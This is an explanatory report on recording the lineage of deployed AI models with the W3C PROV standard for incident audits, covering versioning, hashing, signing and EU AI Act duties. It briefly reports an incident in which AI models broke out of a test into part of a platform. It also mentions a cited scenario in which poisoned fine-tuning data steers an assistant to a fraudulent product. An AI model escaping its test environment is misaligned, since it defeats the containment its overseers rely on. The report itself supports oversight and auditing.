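# Recording how deployed AI models were changed with the W3C PROV data model, for audits after an incident

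## What PROV records and how a deployed model changes

Provenance is the history of what something was made from, what was done to it, and who was responsible. PROV is a standard vocabulary for recording that history in a form that computers can read and organisations can exchange. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it on 30 April 2013. It has no terms specific to artificial intelligence. It was designed with documents, data sets and scientific workflows in mind, but its terms are general enough to describe physical objects such as cars.

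An AI model has a similar history. One company trains it, another may train it further, and engineers keep changing it after the public starts using it. If the model gives someone harmful advice, an investigator has to establish exactly what was running at the time and how it came to be that way. PROV has terms for most of what this record needs, although it was not designed for this purpose.

### Where the standard came from

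A W3C study group, the Provenance Incubator Group, began work on 21 September 2009, according to W3C's *Provenance Incubator Group Wiki*. The same wiki page includes an earlier proposal, made in 1997 by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. He suggested a browser button marked "Oh, yeah?" that readers would press when they lost trust in a page and wanted reasons to believe it.

W3C's *Provenance XG Final Report* (2010) describes three scenarios that the group drew from the 33 use cases it had compiled. One is about a news site that reuses other people's material, and another is about a study of a disease outbreak. In the third, which is close to an AI audit, a contractor has to show that it did the work as agreed, either to collect payment or to settle a dispute. The group wanted proof that would make fraud difficult and combine evidence from several witnesses, while letting a firm keep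 its trade secrets.

A working group to write the standard followed in April 2011. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) traces much of the groundwork to a series of "provenance challenges" that began in 2006. In the first, 17 teams recorded the same brain-imaging workflow, each with its own system. In the second, 14 teams tried to answer questions by combining one another's records. This led to rough agreement on a common model, and the incubator group later found that many existing vocabularies shared the same few core concepts, which PROV adopted. An organisation can keep whatever logs it likes and export them into the common vocabulary when somebody else needs to read them. This is probably the standard's main attraction when a model has passed through two companies with different tools.

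Four of the twelve documents listed in W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013) are Recommendations, W3C's name for standards it endorses, and three of those matter for recording models. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is the data model, which defines the kinds of thing a record can mention and the relations between them. W3C's *PROV-N* (2013) defines a notation for people to read. The third document, on constraints, gives rules for checking whether a set of statements describes a consistent history. The working group closed in 2013, and Dublin Core's *PROV* page describes the specifications as stable. Later additions have been file formats, such as the one in W3C's *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* (2024).

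### Entities, activities and agents

In PROV, an entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an idea. Whoever keeps the record chooses which aspects to hold fixed, and when one of those changes, the record needs a new entity. In W3C's example of someone driving a car from Boston to Cambridge, the car in Boston is one entity and the same car in Cambridge is another, and the drive uses the first and produces the second. PROV also has relations that link several such entities to one changing thing (specialization and alternates), and collections that group entities.

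An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Editing a file and driving to Cambridge are both activities. Nothing can be both an activity and an entity.

In PROV, an agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of running software that bears some responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity or for what another agent did. This responsibility doesn't imply legal blame, so even a grammar checker can be an agent. In this report, "agent" always has the PROV meaning, and "AI agent" means a model that acts through tools such as a web browser.

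Relations connect entities, activities and agents. Suppose Maria, who works for a town council, edits the first version of a flooding report to produce a second. The record in PROV-N might look like this.

```
wasGeneratedBy(ex:report-v2, ex:edit, 2025-03-03T16:00:00)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:report-v2, ex:report-v1)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:edit, ex:maria, -)
wasAttributedTo(ex:report-v2, ex:maria)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:maria, ex:council)
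```

Each line reads like a short sentence, with the subject first inside the brackets and the object second. The prefix "ex:" marks names that belong to this example. A complete file would begin by declaring the web address it stands for.

- The first line records generation. The editing produced version 2 and finished doing so at four in the afternoon on 3 March. Generation is the instant when production is complete, and the entity did not exist before it.
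- The second records a derivation, meaning that someone made version 2 from version 1, or that version 1 affected it in some way.
- The third gives Maria a part in the editing. The hyphen marks an empty slot, where the record could have named a plan, such as the council's written procedure for revising reports.
- The fourth attributes version 2 to her. Attribution is a shorthand for cases where the activity is unknown or beside the point: it implies that she had a part in some activity that produced the version, without naming one.
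- The fifth records delegation. Maria acted for the council, and the council keeps some responsibility for the result. How much, PROV leaves open.

The line `used(ex:edit, ex:report-v1, -)` would record that the editing drew on version 1. This differs from a derivation, which requires that one entity influenced the other. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint and produced the picture, yet few people would say the picture was derived from that paint. PROV does not specify how much influence a derivation requires or how to judge it. This is seldom in doubt for a report on flooding, but for a model trained on billions of web pages, it is much harder to decide which pages influenced it enough to count.

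All of PROV's relation names are in the past tense. Moreau and colleagues explain that the working group chose this form to stress that PROV describes what happened, not what somebody intended or specified. The record can still include an intention as a plan, which is a type of entity.

These statements form a network in which entities, activities and agents are the nodes and relations are the links. Most links point from later things to earlier ones, so a reader can start at the finished report and work backwards. A model's lineage graph is the network of statements about the model and everything it came from.

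### Whose account it is

Each of the five lines above is somebody's claim. The documentation of prov, a Python library for handling PROV files, puts this plainly: the standard captures someone's account of events and not an absolute truth, and two people may make conflicting assertions about the same thing. Suppose the council's clerk keeps a separate record, which contains this line:

```
wasGeneratedBy(ex:report-v2, ex:edit, 2025-03-05T09:00:00)
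```

The clerk's line and Maria's are both well formed, but at most one of their times can be right, and the notation doesn't show which.

PROV was designed to let different and even contradictory descriptions exist side by side because, as Moreau and colleagues put it, there may be no single authoritative source. Its designers inherited this requirement from the incubator group. PROV provides bundles to keep track of who asserted what. A bundle is a named set of PROV statements that is itself an entity, so a record can attribute it to an agent and give its creation time, as it would for a report on flooding. Maria's five lines could form one bundle and the clerk's line another.

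W3C demonstrates this on a draft of its own standard. One bundle, attributed to a contributor named Simon, records how the authors edited the draft. A second, attributed to W3C as an organisation, records the requests and policies under which the draft was published. The editors present the second as the kind of record auditors could use to check whether staff had followed due process. The two accounts differ without conflicting because their authors cared about different things, which is probably more common in practice than conflict.

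The constraints catch some contradictions, but De Nies (2013) notes in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* that PROV statements need not satisfy them, and that "valid" there means something close to "consistent". A false account can therefore pass if it is consistent. It helps to distinguish asserted links in a lineage graph, which rest on the recorder's word even when written in correct PROV-N, from tested links, which somebody has checked against separate evidence.

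### Weights, prompts and fingerprints

A language model computes its replies from a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how far the model's predictions are from what actually comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights are stored in one or more files and, together with the code that runs them, determine what the model computes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Engineers save checkpoints regularly, partly so that they do not lose the whole run in a crash, and the model a company releases is often the checkpoint it liked best.

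Most companies start with a base model that someone else has trained and train it further on a smaller dataset, such as good answers to customers' questions. Both the further training and the resulting model are called a fine-tune. Companies often then train the model on human preferences. People pick the better of two replies to the same question, and the training adjusts the weights to make replies like the preferred ones more likely.

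A full fine-tune can alter every weight and produces a complete new set of files. Training an adapter takes less compute. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while keeping the original weights frozen, and then load alongside them. The original files do not change, but the model may behave quite differently with the adapter than without it.

The system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before every conversation to tell the model what role to play and what to avoid. Users normally do not see it. Anyone with the right access can edit it in a minute, without training the model.

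A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and in practice changing even one character gives a different one. A record can therefore identify a weights file of several hundred gigabytes with a line of text. An investigator who later obtains a file can check whether it is the one the record describes by computing its hash and comparing it with the recorded one. A match does not show who made the file or whether it ever ran.

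The holder of a secret key computes a digital signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly those data. The signature ties a statement to whoever controls the key and exposes later tampering, but it does not show that the statement is true. A company can validly sign a false training record, so the incubator group was right to treat proof of identity as only one ingredient of trust.

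### How a model changes after release

The deployed model a customer uses is a combination of parts, and the operator can change any of them. The most obvious change is to the weights, when the operator finishes another fine-tune and replaces the old weight files. This is also the easiest change to notice afterwards, because the hash of the weights changes.

A new adapter, system prompt or filter leaves the main weights files unchanged. (A filter is a separate program, sometimes a smaller model, that screens users' questions or the model's replies and blocks some of them.) An investigator who checks only the hash of the weights files will find a match and may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. These changes take little time or money, and the people who make them often don't train the models, so the changes may not appear in the training records.

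New serving code is the least visible change. Serving code is the software that loads the weights, runs them on the conversation and turns the output into words. An update might round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, change how randomly the software picks each word, or send part of the traffic to a different model. These updates can change the replies that customers receive, although engineers tend to think of them as maintenance and most probably do no harm.

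The service configuration is everything that produces replies at a given moment, including the weights, adapters, system prompt, filters, settings, routing and serving code.

### The case of Alder and Birch

The following case and both companies in it are invented. Alder develops models and publishes base weights, B0. Birch takes B0, trains it in two stages and runs the result as an assistant for its customers. The year is 2026 and all times are in UTC.

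| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before March | Alder publishes the base weights B0 |
| March | Birch fine-tunes B0 and obtains B1 |
| 2 June | Birch completes further training of B1 on human preferences and obtains B2 |
| 9 June | Birch begins to serve B2 as an assistant |
| 14 June, 10:00 | Birch edits the assistant's system prompt from P7 to P8 |
| 14 June, 15:20 | A customer receives harmful advice from the assistant |
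| 14 June, 18:00 | Birch restores P7 |

In PROV, the three sets of weights, the two prompts and the reply that the customer received are entities. The training runs and the edit to the prompt are activities. Alder, Birch and the employees who acted on Birch's behalf are agents.

The first suspected cause is P8, which had been in place for five hours and twenty minutes. But B2 had been in service for only five days, and it might have given the same advice under P7. Testing the assistant the next morning cannot settle the matter, because on 15 June it is running B2 with P7. The customer was using B2 with P8, provided that the edit had reached every server by 15:20.

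## Deciding what an investigator will need to know

PROV sets no minimum for what a record must contain. Birch could describe every message that passed through its servers, or only the names of its models, and either record could be correct PROV. A sensible way to choose what to record is to list the questions an investigator will have to answer after an incident. These questions vary little between incidents, so a company can prepare for them.

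### Five questions after an incident

Investigators will want to know exactly what was running at the time. For the harmful advice at 15:20 on 14 June, the answer has to cover the whole service configuration on the server that produced the reply. Naming "B2" is not enough, because B2 ran with two different system prompts that day. Evidence of what Birch's engineers meant to run is weaker than evidence of what the server was running.

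They will then ask what had changed since the assistant last behaved well, so they need to know which configuration that was. Suppose Birch tested B2 with P7 on 8 June and found nothing wrong. The most likely causes are then the edit from P7 to P8 and anything Birch did to the filters or serving code that week. But if the last satisfactory tests were on B1 in March, the preference training could also be the cause. Five days without a complaint are much weaker evidence than a test, because perhaps no customer had asked the relevant question. So the record should link test results to the configuration that Birch tested. It should also cover periods without changes, because an investigator may need to establish that nobody changed anything between two dates, and a list of major releases cannot show that.

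The investigator will need the data and instructions that went into each change. For B2, these include the pairs of replies that people compared, the guidance they followed and the training settings. P8 involved no training data, but the investigator will still need to know why it was written, including any instructions its author received. An employee could have written the same prompt by following a poor instruction or by misreading a good one, and Birch would have to fix different things in each case.

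The person who approved a change may not be the person who made it, and the name in a log may belong to an automated account that installs whatever it receives. A useful record distinguishes the employee who wrote P8, the employee who approved it and the software that deployed it. If nobody approved the change, the record should show this, because an empty field could also mean that somebody forgot to fill it in.

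Finally, an investigator will need to know what else carries the same change. Birch may have copied P8 into another product. To find out, the investigator follows the lineage graph forward from P8, against the direction of most PROV links. A computer can do this easily if the other product's record names P8 as a source. If the fault is in B0, it may affect every company that built on those weights, and Alder may not know who they are because it publishes the weights.

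### What each party can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify investigations by what the investigator can get hold of.

- With white-box access, an investigator has the weights, checkpoints, training data and training settings. The typical case is a developer examining its own model.
- With grey-box access, an investigator has the logs, prompts and other traces of the running service, but not the base weights or the data behind them. This is the usual position of a company that runs somebody else's model, and the paper describes it as the most common one in practice.
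- With black-box access, an investigator sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. A regulator called in after the event typically starts here.

The paper illustrates this with an imagined AI assistant at a financial advisory firm that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm shows that a suspect document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator can show that the harm is systematic but cannot tell where it comes from, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model. The authors judged confidence in these three conclusions to be high, medium and low respectively. This is a position paper, and nobody has yet evaluated its method across real investigations.

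In practice, access is often mixed. Birch, for example, has the weights of B0, B1 and B2, the data from its own two stages of training, and everything about the service, but it lacks Alder's training data. Alder has white-box access to B0 but knows nothing of P8 or the customer's conversation unless Birch shares them. The customer has at most a copy of the reply. A regulator starts with that copy and whatever the two companies hand over.

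Time also limits what anyone can collect. An established rule in digital forensics is to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-step order for AI systems, from the shortest-lived evidence to the most durable. The right-hand column below applies their order to the invented case.

| Step | Evidence | How it survives | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
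| 1 | Intermediate results in the memory of the AI chips | Overwritten within or between requests | Almost certainly nobody |
| 2 | The full text given to the model, including the system prompt | Lost with the request unless the service saves it | Birch, if it saved the text |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Lost unless someone is capturing it at the time | Birch, if it was capturing traffic |
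| 4 | Working memory of the serving software | Recoverable in principle, with poor tools | Birch, briefly |
| 5 | Logs of requests, replies and routing | Usually recoverable if logging was on | Birch |
| 6 | Documents that the service looks up to help the model answer | Recoverable, but the collection keeps changing | Birch, if the assistant uses any |
| 7 | Stored actions and memory of an AI agent | Recoverable where the software records them | Birch, if the assistant uses tools |
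| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | Fairly stable | Birch for all three models, Alder for B0 |
| 9 | Training data, training process and lineage | The most stable | Birch for its own training, Alder for B0 |

The evidence at the bottom of the table lasts longest and is often the most useful for working out where a fault came from, but it usually stays with the developer, where the people first affected by the incident cannot get it.

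If P8 caused the harmful advice, the decisive evidence is the text given to the model and the routing log, both of which belong to Birch. Birch may never have saved them, in which case cooperating later won't help. If the fault goes back to B0, Alder probably still has the evidence, but getting permission to see it is difficult. A company therefore has to decide what to log before an incident, though it can sometimes negotiate access to training records afterwards.

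Even with complete evidence, an investigator may be unable to reproduce the incident, because the same configuration can produce different replies to the same question. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list a possible cause that involves no attack: a model that works as intended but still produces something harmful. An investigator should consider this possibility even when the record contains a suspicious change shortly before the incident.

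### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these needs into legal duties, mainly for "high-risk" systems. These are certain AI systems in products covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, and systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. An ordinary customer assistant usually wouldn't be high-risk, but suppose Birch's assistant gives advice in a field that makes it so. Birch would then be its provider, roughly the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name. Birch would probably also be the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, because it runs the assistant itself.

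Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its daily operation. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee when it first assessed the system against the Act, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the logging must be appropriate to the system's purpose. A provider could argue that a log without the prompt version meets this standard, but such a log would be little use to someone investigating the reply at 15:20.

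The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* gives engineers a more demanding interpretation of Article 12, connecting it with logs of individual model outputs, dataset identifiers, and a unique identifier for each run that lets someone reconstruct how the model was made. This probably goes further than the article itself, which is about tracing how a system functions, but it is close to the record an investigator would want.

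Under Article 19, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, for logs under their control, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. activeMind.legal's *Article 18* lists the documents a provider must keep available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, including the technical documentation, the quality management documents and documents on any changes that outside assessors approved. The technical documentation is the nearest thing in the Act to a lineage record, since it has to describe the provider's changes over the system's life and where the training data came from.

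The two periods fit an investigation badly. If a customer complained in January 2027 about the advice of 14 June 2026, a company that kept logs only for the six-month minimum would already have deleted that afternoon's log, but it would keep the documents describing B2 until 2036. An investigator could then learn a good deal about how Birch made the model, but not which prompt it was using.

### Reporting an incident and preserving the system

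Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the consequences that make an incident serious: death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. A first report may be incomplete, which helps a company that needs longer to trace a model's history. Under Article 26, a deployer that finds a serious incident must inform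 the provider and the authorities, and takes on the Article 73 duties if it cannot reach the provider.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes, but it does not have to wait for permission. This rule covers investigations, so it doesn't plainly forbid an emergency repair, which is arguably what Birch was making when it restored P7 at 18:00. Either way, the repair removed evidence, and Birch could have avoided most of the loss by saving the whole service configuration before it changed the prompt back.

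The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of these duties. Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I. The reporting duty in Article 73 kept its original date of 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), seven weeks after the invented incident. It probably still has little practical effect, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed.

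The same regulation gives companies another reason to record their changes. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect will be exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly. A provider relying on this exemption may have to show when its system first went on the market and what it has changed since. A dated lineage graph would be good evidence of both, although it would not establish whether a change was significant.

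When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office usually has sole charge of enforcement. Alder and Birch are separate companies, so a national authority would normally handle their case. The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office order companies to give access to their systems, explain them and retain any data it considers necessary. The office can also enter business premises and copy records. An investigator with these powers need not remain in a black-box position for long, but an order to retain data cannot restore a log that the company has already deleted.

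Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on a very large scale, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into part of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company informed the office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

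The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft on 26 September 2025 in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The draft template has five sections, including one for data about the system. The draft does not cover the separate duty for models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

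Two US state laws cover developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks and developers' published safety plans, so they almost certainly wouldn't cover a single piece of harmful advice.

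### The minimum record

None of these laws names PROV or requires a lineage graph. A company could comply with ordinary logs and written documents, and an investigator would then have to work out which log entry belonged to which version of the model. The table below lists the minimum a company should record to spare the investigator that work. It includes more than the laws require, particularly about prompts and the other products that share a change.

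| Question | Minimum record | In the case of Alder and Birch |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly was running? | For each reply, an identifier of the service configuration that produced it, with a hash or version for every part | B2 with P7 or P8, plus the filters, settings, routing and serving code on that server at 15:20 |
| What had changed since it last behaved well? | A dated entry for every change to any part of the configuration, and test results linked to the configuration tested | The edit at 10:00, the launch of B2 on 9 June, and any earlier tests of B2 or B1 |
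| What data and instructions went into each change? | For training: the starting weights, dataset hashes, settings and written guidance. For a prompt: the old and new texts and the reason for the edit | B0 and the fine-tuning data for B1; B1 and the preference data for B2; P7, P8 and the request behind the edit |
| Who approved it? | The people who made and approved the change, the organisation they acted for, and the time of approval, or a statement that nobody approved it | The Birch employees who wrote and approved P8 |
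| What else carries the same change? | For every model and product, links to the exact weights, adapters and prompts that went into it | Other Birch products that use P8 or B2, and other companies' models derived from B0 |

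## Naming the versions of a model and of the service built on it

The minimum record starts with an identifier for the service configuration behind each reply. Before Birch can assign one, it has to decide which changes create a new configuration. In PROV, this means choosing which aspects of each entity to hold fixed. The rest of the record depends on this choice, because PROV attaches times, people and derivations to entities. If a single entity covers both P7 and P8, nobody can tell from it which prompt a customer got.

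### Which aspects to fix

W3C gives the example of the BBC's news home page, whose address stays the same while its contents change daily. The page linked to a particular story on 3 April 2012 but not on 4 April, so a record about "the BBC news page" can't establish whether a reader saw the link. PROV solves this with one entity for the page in general and another for the page on 3 April. The general entity continued after the 3 April entity ended that night.

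In another example, a traffic light turns from green to red. The green light is an entity with a fixed colour, so it ends when the colour changes and a different entity, the red light, begins. The pole and lamps stay the same. An electrician could reasonably treat the light as one entity for twenty years, but someone investigating a crash needs to treat the green light and the red light as separate entities.

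Birch's prompt edit resembles the traffic light, since one aspect changed while the weights stayed the same. If Birch fixes only the weights, the service remains a single entity from 9 June onwards despite the edit. If it also fixes details such as the number of servers in use, it may record hundreds of entities a day that differ in ways no customer would notice. A sensible rule is to fix any aspect that could change the reply to a given message. When engineers are unsure, they should fix the aspect, because an investigator can ignore a needless distinction but cannot recover one that was never recorded. The rule works less well for weights that change continuously, which need separate treatment.

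### Three levels of name

Birch needs names at three levels. The most general is the product name that customers see, "Birch Assistant". Below it are the service configurations, each in force for a period. C17 is the configuration before the edit on 14 June, and C18 is the one after it. At the lowest level are the parts, such as B2 and P8. In this example, each configuration has seven parts: the weights, the system prompt, a filter for questions, a filter for replies, the settings, the routing and the serving code. Birch uses no adapter, as far as its engineers know.

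PROV has four terms for connecting these levels.

- `specializationOf` links a specific entity to a more general one. The specific entity has all the aspects of the general one and some further aspects of its own, and it exists only while the general one does. C18 is a specialization of Birch Assistant.
- `alternateOf` links two entities that present aspects of the same thing. They may exist at the same time or at different times. C17 and C18 are alternates.
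- A `Collection` is an entity with members, which are entities too. Each configuration is a collection of parts.
- `hadMember` links a collection to one member.

B2 belongs in a `hadMember` line, not a `specializationOf` line, because it is a part of the assistant and not a more specific version of it.

Here is Birch's service before and after the edit.

```
entity(ex:assistant, [ prov:label="Birch Assistant" ])
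entity(ex:C17, [ prov:type='prov:Collection' ])
entity(ex:C18, [ prov:type='prov:Collection' ])

specializationOf(ex:C17, ex:assistant)
specializationOf(ex:C18, ex:assistant)
alternateOf(ex:C18, ex:C17)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:C18, ex:C17, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:C18, -, 2026-06-14T10:00:00Z)

hadMember(ex:C17, ex:B2)
hadMember(ex:C17, ex:P7)
hadMember(ex:C17, ex:question-filter-3)
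hadMember(ex:C17, ex:reply-filter-5)
hadMember(ex:C17, ex:settings-12)
hadMember(ex:C17, ex:routing-4)
hadMember(ex:C17, ex:code-31)

hadMember(ex:C18, ex:B2)
hadMember(ex:C18, ex:P8)
hadMember(ex:C18, ex:question-filter-3)
hadMember(ex:C18, ex:reply-filter-5)
hadMember(ex:C18, ex:settings-12)
hadMember(ex:C18, ex:routing-4)
hadMember(ex:C18, ex:code-31)
```

The `alternateOf` line has no direction and can't include a time, so the record needs the derivation line to show which configuration came first and the generation line to show when the new one began. In PROV, a revision is a derivation in which the new entity is a revised version of the old one.

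The two lists differ only in the prompt. Both contain the entity `ex:B2`, so if the record is right, a change of weights can't explain any difference in behaviour between 09:59 and 10:01.

Alternates may overlap in time, which is useful if the edit took several minutes to spread across the servers and both configurations were in use during that time. When Birch restores P7 at 18:00, it must also decide whether to record the result as a return to C17 or as a new configuration.

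### Why a product name is not evidence

Companies also sell access to models through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests. Each request must name a model, and the name is often an alias, a label that the operator can point at any version. W3C's web addresses for its own documents work similarly. An address with a date in it leads to one particular draft of the PROV data model, while the address without a date leads to the latest version. The editors warn that statements about the undated address have to remain valid as the document behind it changes.

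Suppose Birch offers the assistant through an API as `birch-latest`, and another company's log shows a request to `birch-latest` at 15:20 on 14 June. An investigator can't tell from the alias what handled the request. The alias was the same at 09:00, when it pointed to C17, and would have been the same if Birch had replaced B2 with another firm's model overnight.

The log entry can be matched to a configuration only if Birch has kept a dated record of where the alias pointed. A dated name such as `birch-2026-06-09` is better, but it identifies only the parts of the configuration that Birch meant it to cover. If the date refers to the weights, the name covers both P7 and P8. Companies that build on someone else's model would do better to ask for a configuration identifier with every reply and save it in their own logs.

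### Hashing weights

A hash seems to be the obvious name for each part, and it works well for a system prompt. It works less well for weights, because the same weights can be stored in different files with different hashes.

Suppose B2 has 60 billion weights of two bytes each, or 120 gigabytes in total. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 gigabytes and accepts no file above 50 gigabytes. Birch might therefore upload B2 there as six files and keep it on its own servers as three. Both copies would contain the same weights, but no file in one would have the same hash as any file in the other. Saving the weights in another file format would also change the hashes without changing the weights.

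A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that two models differ. An investigator who finds one should compare the files' layout and format before suspecting tampering.

Quantising a model, by contrast, changes its weights. It stores them at lower precision, for example in four bits each instead of sixteen, which would shrink B2 to about 30 gigabytes. Because the weights are rounded and the model's replies may change, the result is a new entity derived from the old one. PROV can express both situations.

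```
specializationOf(ex:B2-six-files, ex:B2)
specializationOf(ex:B2-three-files, ex:B2)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:B2-4bit, ex:B2)
```

If Birch serves the rounded version, its configurations must list `ex:B2-4bit`. But some serving software rounds the weights while loading them and leaves the files unchanged. The hashes then match even though the model is running at lower precision, and an auditor can detect this only from the recorded settings.

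One way to avoid the problem of split files is to hash the weights themselves. Weights are stored in tensors, which are named grids of numbers that each belong to one part of the model. A program can open the files, sort the tensors by name, write out each one's name, shape, number format and values in an agreed way, and hash the result. The hash is then the same however the tensors are divided among files.

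| What happened | Hashes of the files | Hash of the tensors in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Someone splits the same weights into three files instead of six | Change | Stays the same |
| Someone saves the same weights in another file format | Change | Stays the same if the tensors keep their names, shapes and number format |
| Someone quantises the weights and saves them | Change | Changes |
| Someone edits the tokenizer, the file that governs how text is cut into pieces for the model | That file's hash changes | Stays the same |
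| The serving software rounds the weights as it loads them | Stay the same | Stays the same if computed from the stored files |

Tensor hashing works only if everybody follows exactly the same procedure and the program can read every file format. Converting a model for different software can rename tensors or merge two into one, which changes the hash even if the model computes the same thing. The hash also doesn't cover the tokenizer and other supporting files. Hashing files is cruder, but standard tools already do it and don't need to interpret the contents. Birch should probably record both hashes and publish its tensor-hashing procedure so that an investigator can repeat it.

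### What the OpenSSF specification covers

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that accompanies the model. This file contains a manifest, which lists the model's files with a hash for each, and one digital signature over the whole list. The listed files can include weights, tokenizers, configuration files and data sets. The format also reserves a place for further notes, intended for details such as the sources of the training data.

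The single signature matters because, as Red Hat points out, people can mix files that were signed separately. Somebody could combine half of B1's files with half of B2's, and every signature would pass even though nobody had trained that model. With one signature over the list of files, the check fails. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) says that the checking program should verify the signature, read the expected hashes from the manifest, compute the hashes of the files on disk, and accept the model only if every one matches. Red Hat tested this by signing one of IBM's Granite models and then deleting a configuration file, and verification failed.

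The coalition, an industry group, wants developers to sign a model again whenever they fine-tune or quantise it. It also recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. The signature should then be checked again just before the weights are loaded into memory. This last check is more useful to an investigator than the early signature because, if Birch logs the result, the log links a particular set of files to a particular server at a particular time, which a signature on a download page cannot do.

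The OpenSSF project's software, which it develops with the signing project Sigstore, hashes files rather than tensors. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a component of a model could in principle be a file, a shard of a file or a tensor, but the October 2025 release supports only the first two. Each entry in the manifest pairs a file's path with its hash, so dividing B2 into different files changes the manifest and requires a new signature. Sigstore reports that NVIDIA adopted model signing in its model catalogue in July 2025.

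A signed model is only one part of a service. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the replies a model produces.

### Closing the list of parts

Collections in PROV are open, so the seven parts listed in the `hadMember` lines for C18 are the known ones, and there may have been others. W3C's example is a collection with three listed members that "may have other members".

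If an engineer at Birch had loaded an experimental adapter at noon on 14 June and told nobody, the record of C18 would still be correct PROV. Someone could later add an eighth `hadMember` line for the adapter without contradicting the record, because the first seven lines don't rule out other members. But an investigator who had assumed the list was complete would have blamed the prompt.

While writing the standard, the working group argued about whether it should provide a way to state that a collection is empty or that its membership is complete. In June 2012 one member, Stian Soiland-Reyes, wrote that without this, collections were almost useless for his purposes. Moreau (2012) objected that ruling out complete membership seemed to conflict with the group's own definition of insertion. The final data model has a term for an empty collection but none for a complete one.

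The solution is a closed manifest, a list that Birch declares complete and then hashes. The manifest for C18 might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes.

```
adapter            none
question filter    question-filter-3    sha256:4b1e...
reply filter       reply-filter-5       sha256:c07a...
routing            routing-4            sha256:e92d...
serving code       code-31              sha256:18f6...
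settings           settings-12          sha256:a35c...
system prompt      P8                   sha256:7d20...
weights            B2                   sha256:f6b9...
number of parts    7
complete list      yes
```

The manifest includes the entry "none" because a missing line, like an empty approval field, would be ambiguous. The order and spacing have to follow a fixed rule, or the same parts could give two different hashes. For the same reason, the manifest leaves out dates, which belong in the PROV record. The entry for the weights can be the hash of their own signed manifest, which covers all their files.

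Birch then hashes this list and uses the hash as the configuration's identifier in both the PROV record and the log entry for every reply.

```
entity(ex:C18, [ prov:type='prov:Collection', ex:manifest="sha256:52c8..." ])
```

Adding an eighth part to the list now changes the identifier. If the adapter was running at 15:20, Birch's declaration was false, which is a clearer finding than an omission that PROV permits.

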